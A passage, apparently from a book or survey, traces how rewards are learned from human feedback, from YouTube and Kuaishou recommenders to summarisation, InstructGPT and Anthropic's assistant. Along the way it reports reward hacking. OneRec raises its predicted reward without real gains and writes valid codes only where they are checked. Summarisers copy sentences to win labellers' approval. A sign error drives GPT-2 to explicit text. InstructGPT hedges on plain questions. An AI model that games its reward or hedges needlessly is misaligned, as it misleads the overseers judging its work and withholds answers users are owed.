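People may also say they want things that are bad for them or for others. Milli and colleagues had each person rate roughly twenty tweets, then built a third feed from the ten that person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed. The result may not hold for a full-sized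 feed, because there were so few tweets to choose from and half of them had been picked for engagement.

Still, surveys have a clear advantage in that the platform can choose at random whom to ask and about which item, while a small share of users produces most of the clicks and comments. Adding predicted survey answers to a ranking can also change what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to help rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

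*MTRec* (2025) tries to avoid surveys by inferring satisfaction from behaviour. It uses inverse reinforcement learning and assumes that users act to maximise their total satisfaction, which Kleinberg and colleagues reject. In a week-long test on a short-video service, average viewing time rose by 7%, but it would also have risen if the videos had simply become harder to stop watching.

### Users and paid labellers

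*Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) distinguishes direct feedback, which a person gives to the system, from indirect feedback, which the system gets by observing them. Clicks are indirect, while survey answers and paid comparisons are direct.

| | Click or watch time | Survey answer | Paid comparison of clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges? | Users, especially the most active | A random sample of users, if they respond | Contractors |
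| What do they see? | Whatever the system shows them, in its order | One item, and a question about it | Two clips and written instructions |
| Do they know they are judging? | Often not | Yes | Yes |
| Whose goal do they apply? | Their own at that moment | Their own on reflection | The researchers' |
| How much data is there? | Millions of choices a day on a large service | Answers for a small fraction of views | 700 to 5,500 comparisons per task in 2017 |

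Searchers also choose a result before they have seen the page it links to. When Joachims and colleagues had judges read the full pages instead of the short descriptions in the results, preferences inferred from clicks matched the judges' preferences 78.2% of the time, while the judges agreed with each other 86.4% of the time. A contractor comparing two clips sees both before answering, but has no personal stake in the choice.

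People who don't know their behavior is treated as a judgment have no reason to give the answer that sounds best, but some who do know try to influence the system. Cunningham and colleagues describe users who report or block posts to push them down in other people's feeds, and platforms that limit the effect of these actions. The same risk arises when developers train chat assistants on users' reactions.

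The large number of clicks reduces the effect of random errors, which tend to cancel out, but not of trust bias, because most people err in the same direction. If a million searchers favour the top result because it is at the top, adding clicks from another million will make the estimate more precise but no less biased.

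## Optimising recommendations for a learned reward

Personalised ranking picks the items with the highest scores for one visit, without considering whether the person then watches more videos, closes the app or comes back the next day. Reinforcement learning can account for these later events because it optimises the total reward over a trajectory. But most of a recommender's training data comes from logs of what older systems showed, and someone still has to define the reward.

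### Recommendation as a sequence of decisions

Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, describe how YouTube put this into practice. The user's state is a list of numbers that summarises her history, and a neural network updates it after each video she responds to. The action is a video from a catalogue of millions. The policy also has a list of numbers for each video. It combines the two lists into a score, as in personalised ranking, and turns the scores into probabilities:

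π(a | s) = exp(score of video a) / sum of exp(score) over all videos

The reward reflects what the user does with the video, and is zero if she doesn't click on it. The return adds up rewards over the next four to ten hours, so a video that starts an evening of viewing has a higher return than one she clicks on just before leaving.

REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, makes each recommendation more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. Its update is the COACH formula with the return in place of the trainer's score. In the first version of the system, engineers defined the reward directly from clicks and watch time, so there was no learned reward model.

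### Correcting for the old recommender

REINFORCE is an on-policy algorithm, so it assumes that the current policy chose the videos in its data. At YouTube, new data arrived only every few hours, and much of it came from other recommenders. The logs therefore contained many outcomes for videos that older systems recommended often and few for other videos.

Chen and colleagues demonstrate the problem with ten items whose rewards range from 1 to 10. The old policy shows the worst item most often and the best one least often. Without a correction, the new policy ends up showing each item with a probability proportional to its reward multiplied by its frequency in the log.

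| Item (and its reward) | Share of the log | New policy without correction | New policy with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.2% | 4.5% | 0% |
| 5 | 10.9% | 13.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 9.1% | 13.6% | 0% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 4.5% | 100% |

The uncorrected policy shows the best item no more often than the worst. Its average reward is 5.5, higher than the old policy's 4 but far below the maximum of 10.

The correction multiplies each update by π(a | s)/β(a | s), where π is the probability that the new policy would show the video and β is the probability that the old system would. If the new policy would show a video 10% of the time and the old one showed it 2% of the time, each appearance in the log counts five times.

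YouTube had to approximate this correction. Many of the older recommenders had not recorded their probabilities, so a second output of the same network estimated β from the logs. An exact correction would also include the ratios for all later recommendations, but their product varies enormously (five ratios of 2 multiply to 32). Chen and colleagues kept only the ratio for the current recommendation, which introduces a small bias but makes the updates much less erratic. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the correction to several steps.

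The team also capped the ratio at about 20. When they raised the cap to about 148, watch time fell by 0.52%, possibly because the policy learned too much from a few rare videos that happened to do well.

No ratio can correct for a video that the old system never showed. The team therefore had the policy sample some of its recommendations in proportion to their probabilities, instead of always choosing the most probable videos. In a test, training on such data from 5% of users raised watch time by 0.07%.

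In a live test, the correction nearly tripled the share of recommendations going to videos outside the most frequently recommended ones. Watch time did not change significantly, but people viewed 0.53% more videos, which the team took as a sign of greater enjoyment. This is weak evidence, since people can also view more videos when they can't find one they like.

Some robot-control algorithms avoid the mismatch by keeping each new policy close to the one that collected the data. Chen and colleagues considered this unsuitable for recommenders because catalogues and users' behaviour change quickly, so the policy has to change a lot. They still tested a KL penalty, which grows as the new policy's probabilities move away from the old one's, and found no further improvement.

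### Recommending several videos at once

YouTube shows a page of videos, but the corrected policy puts nearly all its probability on the single best one. Chen and colleagues therefore changed what the algorithm maximises. If the system draws K videos independently and removes duplicates, the chance that a given video appears on the page is

1 − (1 − π)^K

Training on this chance instead of π multiplies each update by K(1 − π)^(K−1). With K = 16, the value YouTube first used, the effect is:

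| Probability π of the video | Chance that it is on the page | Multiplier for the update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15% | 13.8 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 3.3 |
| 0.3 | 99.7% | 0.08 |

The probability of recommending a good video rises quickly while it is low. Once the video is almost certain to appear, the updates nearly stop, which leaves probability for other good videos. The derivation assumes that a user responds to at most one video per page and that a video's value does not depend on the others shown. Neither assumption is strictly true, but watch time rose by 0.85% compared with the ordinary correction, while the number of videos viewed fell by 0.16%. Each successful change became the baseline for the next test, so the gains cannot be added together, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes.

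### Survey answers in the reward

This system could maximise watch time well, but watch time is only a rough measure of what people value. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2021) added a learned estimate of satisfaction to the reward in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*. They worked at Google on a large platform they did not name. YouTube later adopted a similar measure of satisfaction.

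The platform asked randomly chosen users to rate, from 1 to 5, an item they had recently viewed. More than two million answers showed that people who had watched the same fraction of an item could differ widely in how satisfied they were. But only about 2% responded, and the platform had thousands of engagement records for every answer. The team therefore trained a reward model to predict whether a given user would rate a given item 4 or 5. This model shared most of its network with the policy, but training it could not change the shared part.

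At first, they multiplied the engagement reward by the predicted probability of satisfaction. This reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement. Removing the reward when the probability was 0.75 or less worked better. An item with an engagement reward of 10 and a 90% chance of satisfying the user then gets 9, while an item with the same engagement reward and a 60% chance gets nothing instead of 6.

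| Measure | Change after more than a month |
|---|---|
| Satisfying engagement, as predicted by a separate model | +0.23% |
| Unsatisfying engagement, as predicted by the same separate model | −0.93% |
| Five-star survey answers | +0.48% |
| One- and two-star survey answers | −1.89% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
| Dismissals of recommended items | −3.03% |

The first two rows alone would be weak evidence, because one model's predictions could share another's errors. The improvements in likes, dislikes and dismissals are better evidence, because the reward model did not use any of the three. The survey answers may still be unrepresentative. Most were favourable, perhaps because people tend to respond about items they enjoyed. The team gave unfavourable answers more weight in training, but we still can't know from this what the other 98% would have said.

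### Ranking a page and leaving it

The YouTube policy only nominated candidates, and a separate ranking stage ordered them. That stage had used a hand-designed formula with automatically tuned weights to combine predictions such as the chance of a click and the expected watch time. In *Learned Ranking Function*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) replaced the formula with a small neural network trained to maximise long-term satisfaction.

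They assume that a user looks down the list and, at each video, clicks, moves on or abandons the page. Abandoning the page is not worth zero, because she may return to YouTube later through another page. The value of a click is therefore its lift: the expected future reward if she clicks, minus the expected future reward if she abandons the page. The best order sorts videos by

P(click) / (P(click) + P(abandon)) × lift

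Suppose video A has a 10% chance of a click, a 10% chance that the user abandons the page, and a lift of 4. Its score is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.1) × 4 = 2. Video B has a 5% chance of a click, a 1% chance of abandonment and a lift of 3, so its score is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.01) × 3 = 2.5. B should come first, although people click on A twice as often and get more from it, because A makes 10% of them leave before they reach B.

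The network has about 10,000 parameters, and each version trains on the recommendations it makes to about 1% of traffic. This makes the training on-policy, so it needs no correction for an older system's choices. The first version improved the satisfaction measure by 0.21% over the old formula, and adding the model of clicks and abandonment improved it by another 0.66%.

To test whether lift mattered, Wu and colleagues set the value of abandonment to zero. Satisfaction from recommendations on the page rose by 0.2%, but satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46%.

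### PrefRec and its scripted judge

Surveys cover one item at a time. In *PrefRec*, Xue, Sun and colleagues (2022) instead applied the full comparison method from robotics to recommendation. They wanted to increase how much people view per visit and how often they return, but it is hard to tell which video brought someone back. They proposed that a person could compare two users' histories and pick the one that went better.

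The team recorded the activity of about 100,000 users of a short-video platform over several months. They sampled 20,000 pairs of users and took 100 consecutive recommendation requests from each user's history. They then fitted a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula and trained a policy on its rewards.

Training only on stored histories also means that the policy may choose items unlike any in the data, for which the reward model's predictions are unreliable. The team therefore also trained a network to estimate how good each state is. The training weighted underestimates at 0.7 and overestimates at 0.3, which shifted the estimates towards the better outcomes in the data. The policy could then do better than the average past behaviour without the estimates depending on untested recommendations.

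Although the title refers to "human preferences", the histories were compared by a script, which was intended to choose the one with rising engagement. The script divided the length of each session by that user's average session length and rounded down to a level from 0 to 5. For a user who averages 10 requests per session, a session of 25 requests is level 2 and one of 9 is level 0. It scored visiting frequency in the same way, using the time between visits, except that shorter gaps gave higher levels. It then chose the history with the larger total.

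The total does not depend on the order of the sessions. It is 10 if this user's sessions grow from 10 to 20, 30 and 40 requests, and also if they shrink from 40 to 30, 20 and 10. So the script actually preferred sessions above the user's average, whether or not engagement was rising.

| Goal | Best alternative method | PrefRec | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer sessions | 0.350 | 0.423 | 21% |
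| More frequent visits | 1.141 | 1.771 | 55% |
| Both | 1.064 | 1.379 | 30% |

The scores are average levels, computed from the histories of users left out of training and weighted towards sessions that the new policy was likely to produce. The evaluation thus used the same levels as the script, and no real user received PrefRec's recommendations. The results show that the reward model could recover a numerical measure from comparisons and that the policy could improve on that measure offline, but not that people would agree with the script. A person who saw a user's sessions grow longer might worry about the user instead of approving.

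### OneRec

PrefRec chose items by comparing lists of numbers. A generative recommender instead generates an item's identifier token by token, as a language model generates text, which makes it easier to use training methods from language models. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), by a team at the short-video company Kuaishou, describes a generative recommender that replaced the usual retrieval and ranking stages for about a quarter of requests on the company's main apps.

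OneRec gives each video a code of three tokens, from coarse to fine. The tokens come from clustering videos by their content and by which ones the same people watch. Each token has 8,192 possible values, so there are about 550 billion possible codes. The catalogue has billions of videos, so most codes match no video.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the codes of videos that people watched. But the old recommender chose which videos to show, so imitation alone tends to reproduce the old recommender's limits. The team therefore added reinforcement learning with a reward model called P-Score, which predicts clicks, likes, comments, long views and other behaviours, and combines what it has learned about them into a single score for each user and video. Engineers set the weight of each behaviour in the training loss.

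For 1% of users, the policy generates 512 videos each, and P-Score rates them. The training algorithm is a variant of group-relative policy optimisation, which comes from language-model research and compares each output with others for the same request:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four videos have rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training makes the last video more probable and the first less probable. The update multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the video's new probability to its old one. In the original algorithm, this ratio has no upper limit when the advantage is negative, so a low-reward video that has become much more probable can cause a very large update. OneRec limits the ratio to keep training stable.

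Supervised training on what people watched continues alongside reinforcement learning. The team found that this kept the model stable enough without a KL penalty, which would keep the policy close to its starting point.

In a week-long live test on 5% of traffic, the team compared the old multi-stage recommender with the policy alone and with a version in which the reward model selected from the videos the policy generated.

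| Change from the old recommender | Kuaishou, policy alone | Kuaishou, with selection | Kuaishou Lite, policy alone | Kuaishou Lite, with selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.01% | +0.54% | +0.06% | +1.24% |
| Watch time | +0.07% | +1.98% | +0.05% | +3.28% |
| Videos viewed | +1.98% | +2.52% | +2.40% | +3.39% |
| Likes | −2.00% | +2.43% | −2.64% | +1.49% |
| Follows | −2.88% | +3.24% | −2.75% | +2.28% |
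| Comments | −1.56% | +5.27% | −2.23% | +3.20% |

The policy alone matched the old system on time spent in the app but got fewer likes, follows and comments. Almost all of the improvement in time came from using the reward model again to choose what to show. Matching the old system was still useful because OneRec cost about a tenth as much to run. In a separate comparison, training on P-Score increased time in the app by 0.26% on Kuaishou and 0.22% on Kuaishou Lite, so reinforcement learning helped, but less than selecting with the reward model.

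### Side effects of OneRec's rewards

Before using P-Score, the team tried a simpler reward, the predicted probability that a person would view the video. When the policy generated 128 videos per request, reinforcement learning on this reward increased time in the app by 0.38% but cut the number of videos viewed by 2.65%. With 32 videos, time rose by 0.49% and views fell further, by 3.69% according to the report but by 5.9% when calculated from its figures for the two versions. With 512 videos, views rose by 1.97%. All these versions had 4% to 16% fewer views than the old recommender, but the model without reinforcement learning did too, so the reward explains only part of the loss. With P-Score, views rose slightly on both apps.

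The team also found that training on the current policy's outputs, rather than the pretrained model's, raised the predicted reward by 5.61% but time in the app by only 0.04%. They attribute this gap to slight reward hacking caused by a poorly chosen reward.

Reinforcement learning also made more than half of the generated codes invalid. A negative advantage lowers the probability of a bad video's code, and most of that probability moves to the code that was already most probable. Other valid codes can then become almost as improbable as codes that match no video.

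To fix this, the team added a format reward. From 128 generated codes, the program chose five at random, gave the valid ones an advantage of 1, and ignored the invalid ones. The share of valid codes rose to 95%, and time in the app increased by 0.13%. When the program instead chose the five most probable codes, these soon became 100% valid, but validity across all 128 rose and then fell, because the model had learned to produce valid codes only where the training checked for them.

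Finally, OneRec showed many more clips from accounts that repackage other people's videos, unless a filter removed them. The team multiplied the reward for such clips by a factor below 1 whenever their share passed a chosen limit. This cut views of these clips by 9.59% without reducing watch time, but engineers again had to decide what the reward left out.

### With or without a reward model

Kuaishou's later systems moved away from a separate reward model. According to *OneSearch-V2* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), OneRec-V2 learns directly from users' behaviour, such as watch time adjusted for video length. Chen, Wang and colleagues' own system, which generates product codes for searches in Kuaishou's online shop, learns in a similar way. They argue that a reward model learns from a small, unrepresentative part of the logs, that the policy can exploit the reward model's errors, and that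 periodic retraining is too slow to keep up with new products and searches.

OneSearch-V2 calculates a product's reward by adding three numbers: a fixed amount if the user clicked on or bought it, an estimate of its click rate based on past behaviour, and a grade from 0 to 3 for how well it fits the search. A separate reward gives partial credit when the first tokens of a product's code match those of a product the user chose. The method doesn't train a separate model of users' preferences, but it still relies on learned or estimated rewards, including automatic grades from the shop's existing relevance system.

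In offline tests with the new rewards and training method, the top ten included a product the user bought 22.7% of the time, compared with 22.2% for the earlier reward system. The new method did slightly worse for products the user clicked on, at 25.0% versus 25.4%. In live tests, the full system raised orders by 2.11%, but it also included a new way of interpreting searches, so the gain can't be credited to the rewards alone.

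*GenRec* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept a reward model for the online shop JD.com because clicks and purchases are too rare to train on directly. When a policy generates many products for one request, the user has usually responded to only a few, so her actions give no information about the rest. A reward model can score every product. To limit the reward model's errors, the team gave zero reward to products that failed a relevance check and the highest reward in the group to products the user had clicked on or bought. Instead of a KL penalty, they added a term that keeps the clicked and purchased products probable.

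| Training | Finds a product the user chose in the top 50 | Highest reward with one generated product | Invalid codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 71.9% | 0.103 | 4.96% |
| Reinforcement learning, full method | 74.4% | 0.121 | 2.68% |
| Without the relevance check | 70.2% | 0.107 | 1.96% |
| Without the term for chosen products | 72.5% | 0.118 | 6.03% |

Without the relevance check, the policy earned a higher reward than the supervised model but found fewer products that people wanted. It also produced fewer invalid codes, which fits the team's explanation that it had learned to write valid codes for irrelevant products. In a month-long live test, the supervised model raised purchases by 7.3% over the existing system, and adding reinforcement learning brought the gain to 8.7%.

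The case for a reward model is stronger when the system chooses the order of a whole list. Ten items have more than 3.6 million possible orders, and a log records the user's response to only one of them. *ReAlign* (Yan and Li, 2026) trained a reward model that multiplies each item's value by the probability that the user reaches it, and adds the results. If 40% of users leave after the first item, putting an item worth 3 before one worth 2 gives 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.2, while the reverse order gives 3.8. The model can score orders that nobody has seen, although Yan and Li tested the method only offline. It learns each item's value for clicks, watch time, likes and shares separately, but people still set the weight of each by hand.

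## The move to language models

Researchers were training text systems on people's reactions before OpenAI brought the comparison method to language. Much of this work was in machine translation, because a bilingual reader can rate a translation far faster than write one, and websites that offer translations can collect ratings from users for free. Researchers working with simulated robots could check people's answers against a hidden score, but translation researchers had no such score, so they first had to find out whether the ratings measured quality at all.

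### Ratings, clicks and chats

In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) tried to use ratings to improve translation programs that had already learned from human translations. The program produced one translation of each sentence, which was rated with a single number. It received no correct translation and no indication of where its mistakes were. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible twenty-word translations.

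The team simulated human ratings by calculating BLEU, a score for overlap with a human translation, and distorting it. They rounded it to a few levels, adjusted it to imitate harsh or generous raters, and added random errors modelled on people's ratings of 7,200 sentences. With undistorted ratings, the average BLEU score rose by 2.82 points for German to English (from 38.26) and by 1.08 for Chinese to English (from 32.79). It still rose by at least a point when every rating was either good or bad. Random errors as large as those of real raters cut the gains by about 30%.

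The test was favourable because the programs had already seen over 95% of these sentences in earlier training. On new text, training on ratings improved German translation by 1.82 points and Chinese by 0.86, compared with 1.48 and 1.18 for further training on human translations.

Real users were harder to learn from. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) studied 148,000 star ratings of about 69,000 product titles that the online marketplace eBay had translated from English into Spanish. Half of the titles had five stars. Three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the titles again, and their average ratings did not correlate with the users'. The users may have been rating the product or its photograph rather than the translation. Training directly on the star ratings worked no better than training on randomised ones.

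The team then used clicks as feedback. A Spanish shopper might search eBay for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock). eBay translated the search into English, found products, and translated their titles back into Spanish, sometimes using "cerradura", a different word for lock. The team collected about 164,000 titles that shoppers had clicked on and rewarded the program for using the shopper's words. BLEU rose from 28.4 to 34.5, but training towards the same logged translations without this reward had reached 34.4. The reward had a clearer effect on the share of search words that appeared in the titles, which rose from 63% to 68%.

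The star ratings may have failed because users were careless or because the feedback took the form of ratings. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, tested ratings against pairwise comparisons under better conditions. Sixteen university students who knew German and English rated 800 translations from 1 to 5, and 14 others compared the same translations in pairs. Agreement was 0.23 among the raters and 0.24 among those who compared pairs, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Adjusting for strict and generous raters raised the raters' agreement to 0.28.

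The team fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to the comparisons and another to the adjusted ratings. The model fitted to the ratings was better, and training on its predictions improved translation by more than one BLEU point. A simple adjustment had corrected much of the difference between raters' scales, which weakens the argument that people need comparisons because they don't share a scale. The students agreed with their own earlier answers more often when comparing than when rating, but the groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

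Dialogue researchers tried to avoid using explicit judgements. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues recorded people's conversations with chatbots and later derived several rewards from the recordings. They trained new policies on the recordings alone and tested them by having people chat with them. The new policies did significantly better than those trained with earlier off-policy methods.

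### Style and copying in 2019

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the 2017 method to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 774 million parameters. In two tasks, the model continued passages from books in a happier or more vividly descriptive style. In the other two, it summarised news articles and Reddit posts.

At first, the team asked labellers (the people paid to judge the texts) for ratings from 1 to 10. Good labellers used the scale differently, scores could bunch together at 7 and 8, and standards drifted as the model changed, as they had for the virtual dogs in the COACH study. The team switched to showing four texts and asking for the best one. A labeller then has to read the opening passage only once for four options. The reward model gives each text a number r, and the predicted chance that the labeller picks text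 b is

P(b) = exp(r_b) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula extended to four options. If one text has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, the labeller picks it with a probability of 2.718/5.718, or 48%.

Training on 5,000 choices was enough to teach the model to continue text in a given style. Labellers preferred the new continuations to the original model's 88% of the time when the target style was happy and 86% of the time when it was descriptive. Using 20,000 choices brought little or no further improvement.

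The team collected up to 60,000 choices for each summarisation task, and the model learned to copy whole sentences. It did so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of Reddit cases and 84% of news cases, but they slightly preferred the first three sentences of the source to the model's summaries.

The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries, and found 26 and 29 accurate. A model that had first learned from human summaries rephrased more, but only 11 of its Reddit summaries and 20 of its news summaries were accurate. Copying is also quick to check, so a labeller in a hurry had a reason to favour it. The reward model probably learned the labellers' choices quite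 well, but those choices didn't match what the researchers wanted.

Another failure came from a programming error that reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever the labellers liked least. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty for moving away from the original model, and the text stayed fluent. The instructions told labellers to reject sexually explicit continuations, so the model soon wrote only those, whatever the opening. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggested that labellers should be able to stop a run, as workers can stop a Toyota assembly line by pulling a cord.

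### Closer work with labellers in 2020

Ziegler and colleagues collected labellers' choices among summaries while the policy was training, as in the 2017 experiments. This made quality hard to control, because a careless labeller's answers could reach the reward model before anyone noticed. They recommended collecting answers in batches instead.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, followed this advice and worked much more closely with the labellers. The researchers trained the labellers on examples, answered questions in a shared chat room, discussed disagreements by video, and dismissed the weakest labellers. Labellers wrote down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the Reddit post, which revealed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. They then compared two summaries and marked their confidence on a nine-point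 scale.

People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those by the posts' own authors 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. The best model trained with feedback, which had 6.7 billion parameters, was preferred about 65% of the time after a correction for length that lowered the figure by about five points.

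The reward model had learned more than to favour copying. When the team swapped people's roles in a summary, so that the wrong person did something, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. But it also favoured longer summaries. When labellers improved a summary and made it shorter, the model scored the edited version higher 63% of the time, whereas people preferred it 76% of the time.

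The data took thousands of hours of labelling, and training the larger policy took the equivalent of about 320 days on a single graphics processor. The researchers could not afford to test whether a model would have done as well by imitating good summaries that people wrote in the same number of hours. The results show that training on comparisons improved on the existing summaries, many of which were hasty, but they don't show whether comparisons are the best use of labellers' time.

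### From summaries to any request

InstructGPT extended the method from one task to almost anything a customer might type. Ouyang and colleagues took most of the requests from a website where customers tried out OpenAI's models, and labellers wrote the rest. For the reward model's training data, labellers ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 requests. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and one of nine contains 36, so the data held between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

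These pairs are far from independent. When the team shuffled them all together, the reward model overfitted, memorising the data in a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from one request in the same update solved the problem.

InstructGPT was based on GPT-3, but labellers preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. In tasks where the answer should use only information from the request, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. However, the labellers had not written most of the requests, so they had to guess what the customers wanted. They also prioritised helpfulness during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

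Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected comparisons during conversations. A worker wrote a message, received two replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued from there. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. A reward model trained mainly on one data set did much worse than chance on the other, but one trained on both did well.

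In the provocation task, workers always continued from the worse reply, so the conversations deteriorated and the data contained little about how to respond well. The team later recommended picking the better reply in both tasks.

Anthropic also supervised its workers less closely than OpenAI did. It mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and chose workers by spot-checking their writing. It told them that lying isn't helpful, but they often preferred replies with web links that didn't work.

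| | Judgements | Labellers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 5,000 choices for each style, up to 60,000 for each kind of summary | Freelancers from the company Scale AI | 38% between labellers on happy style, 46% on Reddit summaries |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 64,832 comparisons | At least 36 contractors | 72% between labellers, 77% with researchers on a subset |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Rankings for about 33,000 requests | About 40 contractors | 73% between labellers |
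| Bai and colleagues | About 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harm | Online workers, about 20 of whom supplied some 80% of the data | 63% with researchers |

Random guessing would give 25% agreement in the first row and 50% in the others. If we rescale the figures so that guessing is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, labellers' agreement with each other on Reddit summaries rose from 0.28 in 2019 to 0.44 in 2020. Their agreement with researchers rose from 0.17 to 0.54. The 0.17 comes from the 2019 paper's appendix, while the figure in its main text gives 0.28. Closer supervision seems to have helped in either case.

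On the same scale, Anthropic's workers and researchers agreed at only 0.26, but their comparisons still trained a useful assistant. This is less surprising because Stiennon and colleagues also found that leaving out workers with poor agreement did not improve their reward model.

### The three fields side by side

| | Robot control | Recommendation | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is compared? | Two clips of one or two seconds | An item the user chose and one she didn't, or two users' histories | Two to nine texts for the same request |
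| Who judges? | Contractors or the researchers | Users, often without knowing it, or a script | Paid labellers with instructions |
| What does the reward model read? | Sensor readings and actions, or screen images | Records of the user and the item | The request and the whole answer |
| How long is an episode? | A whole attempt, with a reward at every step | From one request to several hours of viewing | One answer, with one reward at the end |
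| What does the policy start from? | Random behaviour in 2017, often demonstrations by 2026 | Logs of an older recommender's choices | A language model that can already write |

Of the three fields, language models have the shortest chain of consequences. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT by treating each request as a complete episode, in which the model answered and received its reward before getting another request at random. A robot that pushes crumbs under a plate has to deal with them later, and a recommender that bores a user may lose her for a month. InstructGPT's answer to one request had no effect on the next request, so the algorithm didn't have to work out which of many past decisions had caused a late success. This made training simpler, but it also meant the reward could not reflect what happened after the user read the answer.

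The texts in a comparison also answer the same request, whereas the clips of simulated robots usually began in different situations. Labellers comparing texts therefore don't have to allow for a lucky or unlucky start.

### Steering a model that can already write

The largest change is in the table's last row. GPT-2 chooses from 50,257 tokens at every step, so there are more than 10²²⁵ possible 48-token summaries, and almost none of them is a sentence. If the policy had started from random behaviour, labellers would have had to compare strings of nonsense. In the Atari experiments, people could at least see which of two random players did better.

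A pretrained language model is already likely to produce fluent text, so labellers choose between readable drafts from the start. The reward model also benefits from pretraining because it starts as a copy of a language model, with a new output that produces a number, and doesn't have to learn English from the comparisons. The Atari reward models, by contrast, had to use a few thousand comparisons to learn both what the images showed and what people wanted.

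Fine-tuning InstructGPT took less than 2% as much computing as pretraining the largest GPT-3 model. Pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, a unit equal to a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second. Supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60.

InstructGPT also followed some instructions that its fine-tuning had hardly covered. More than 96% of the fine-tuning data was in English, but the model could write a story in French and answer questions about computer code. Ouyang and colleagues give only examples of this and do not measure how often it worked. GPT-3 could do these things too with careful prompting, so fine-tuning probably made existing abilities easier to use instead of creating them. The sign error of 2019 is further evidence for this, because the original model must already have been able to write the explicit text that training brought out.

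Training on human feedback can also teach a model its labellers' habits and weaken its other abilities. InstructGPT often hedged when a question had a plain answer, and the team suspected this was because they had told labellers to reward modesty about uncertain claims. Its scores also fell on some reading-comprehension and translation tests. Mixing pretraining text into the updates reduced these losses, but InstructGPT still did worse than GPT-3 on those tests. At Anthropic, the same kind of training made small models worse on many tests, but improved models with 13 and 52 billion parameters on tests that gave no worked examples.

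Ibarz and colleagues had already used a competent policy as a starting point, by first training Atari agents to imitate human players and then improving them with comparisons. But those demonstrations came from the same game the agent would play, while a language model's pretraining covers a vast range of subjects and is useful for almost any later task.

### Control research or ranking research

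Each of the four language projects included at least two of the six people who wrote the 2017 control research paper on robots and games. Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei co-wrote the 2019 paper on style and summaries. Christiano and Amodei worked on the 2020 summaries, Christiano and Jan Leike on InstructGPT, and Brown and Amodei on Anthropic's assistant.

The papers give two accounts of where the method came from. Ouyang and colleagues write that it was first developed for simple simulated robots and Atari games, and Ziegler and colleagues say that they followed the 2017 paper when they asked people to pick the best text. But Stiennon and colleagues trace their reward model to learning to rank, the study of how to train search engines to order results, and cite Joachims's work on clicks. They describe the training of simulated agents as "a related line of research".

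Each account is right about a different part of the method. The reward model's loss was already common in search and recommendation, where the model's scores usually determined the final choice directly. The idea of training a separate policy on the scores, then collecting new comparisons of that policy's outputs, came to language models from work on robots and games. Lambert and colleagues likewise conclude that RLHF borrowed its optimisation methods from control. They add that the RLHF literature rarely mentions inverse reinforcement learning, despite its closely related aims.

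From about 2015, language researchers used reinforcement learning to raise automatic scores such as BLEU and ROUGE. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to translations a year before OpenAI's first experiments with text. The KL penalty came from Jaques's work on generating music and dialogue, which both OpenAI papers on summaries cite.

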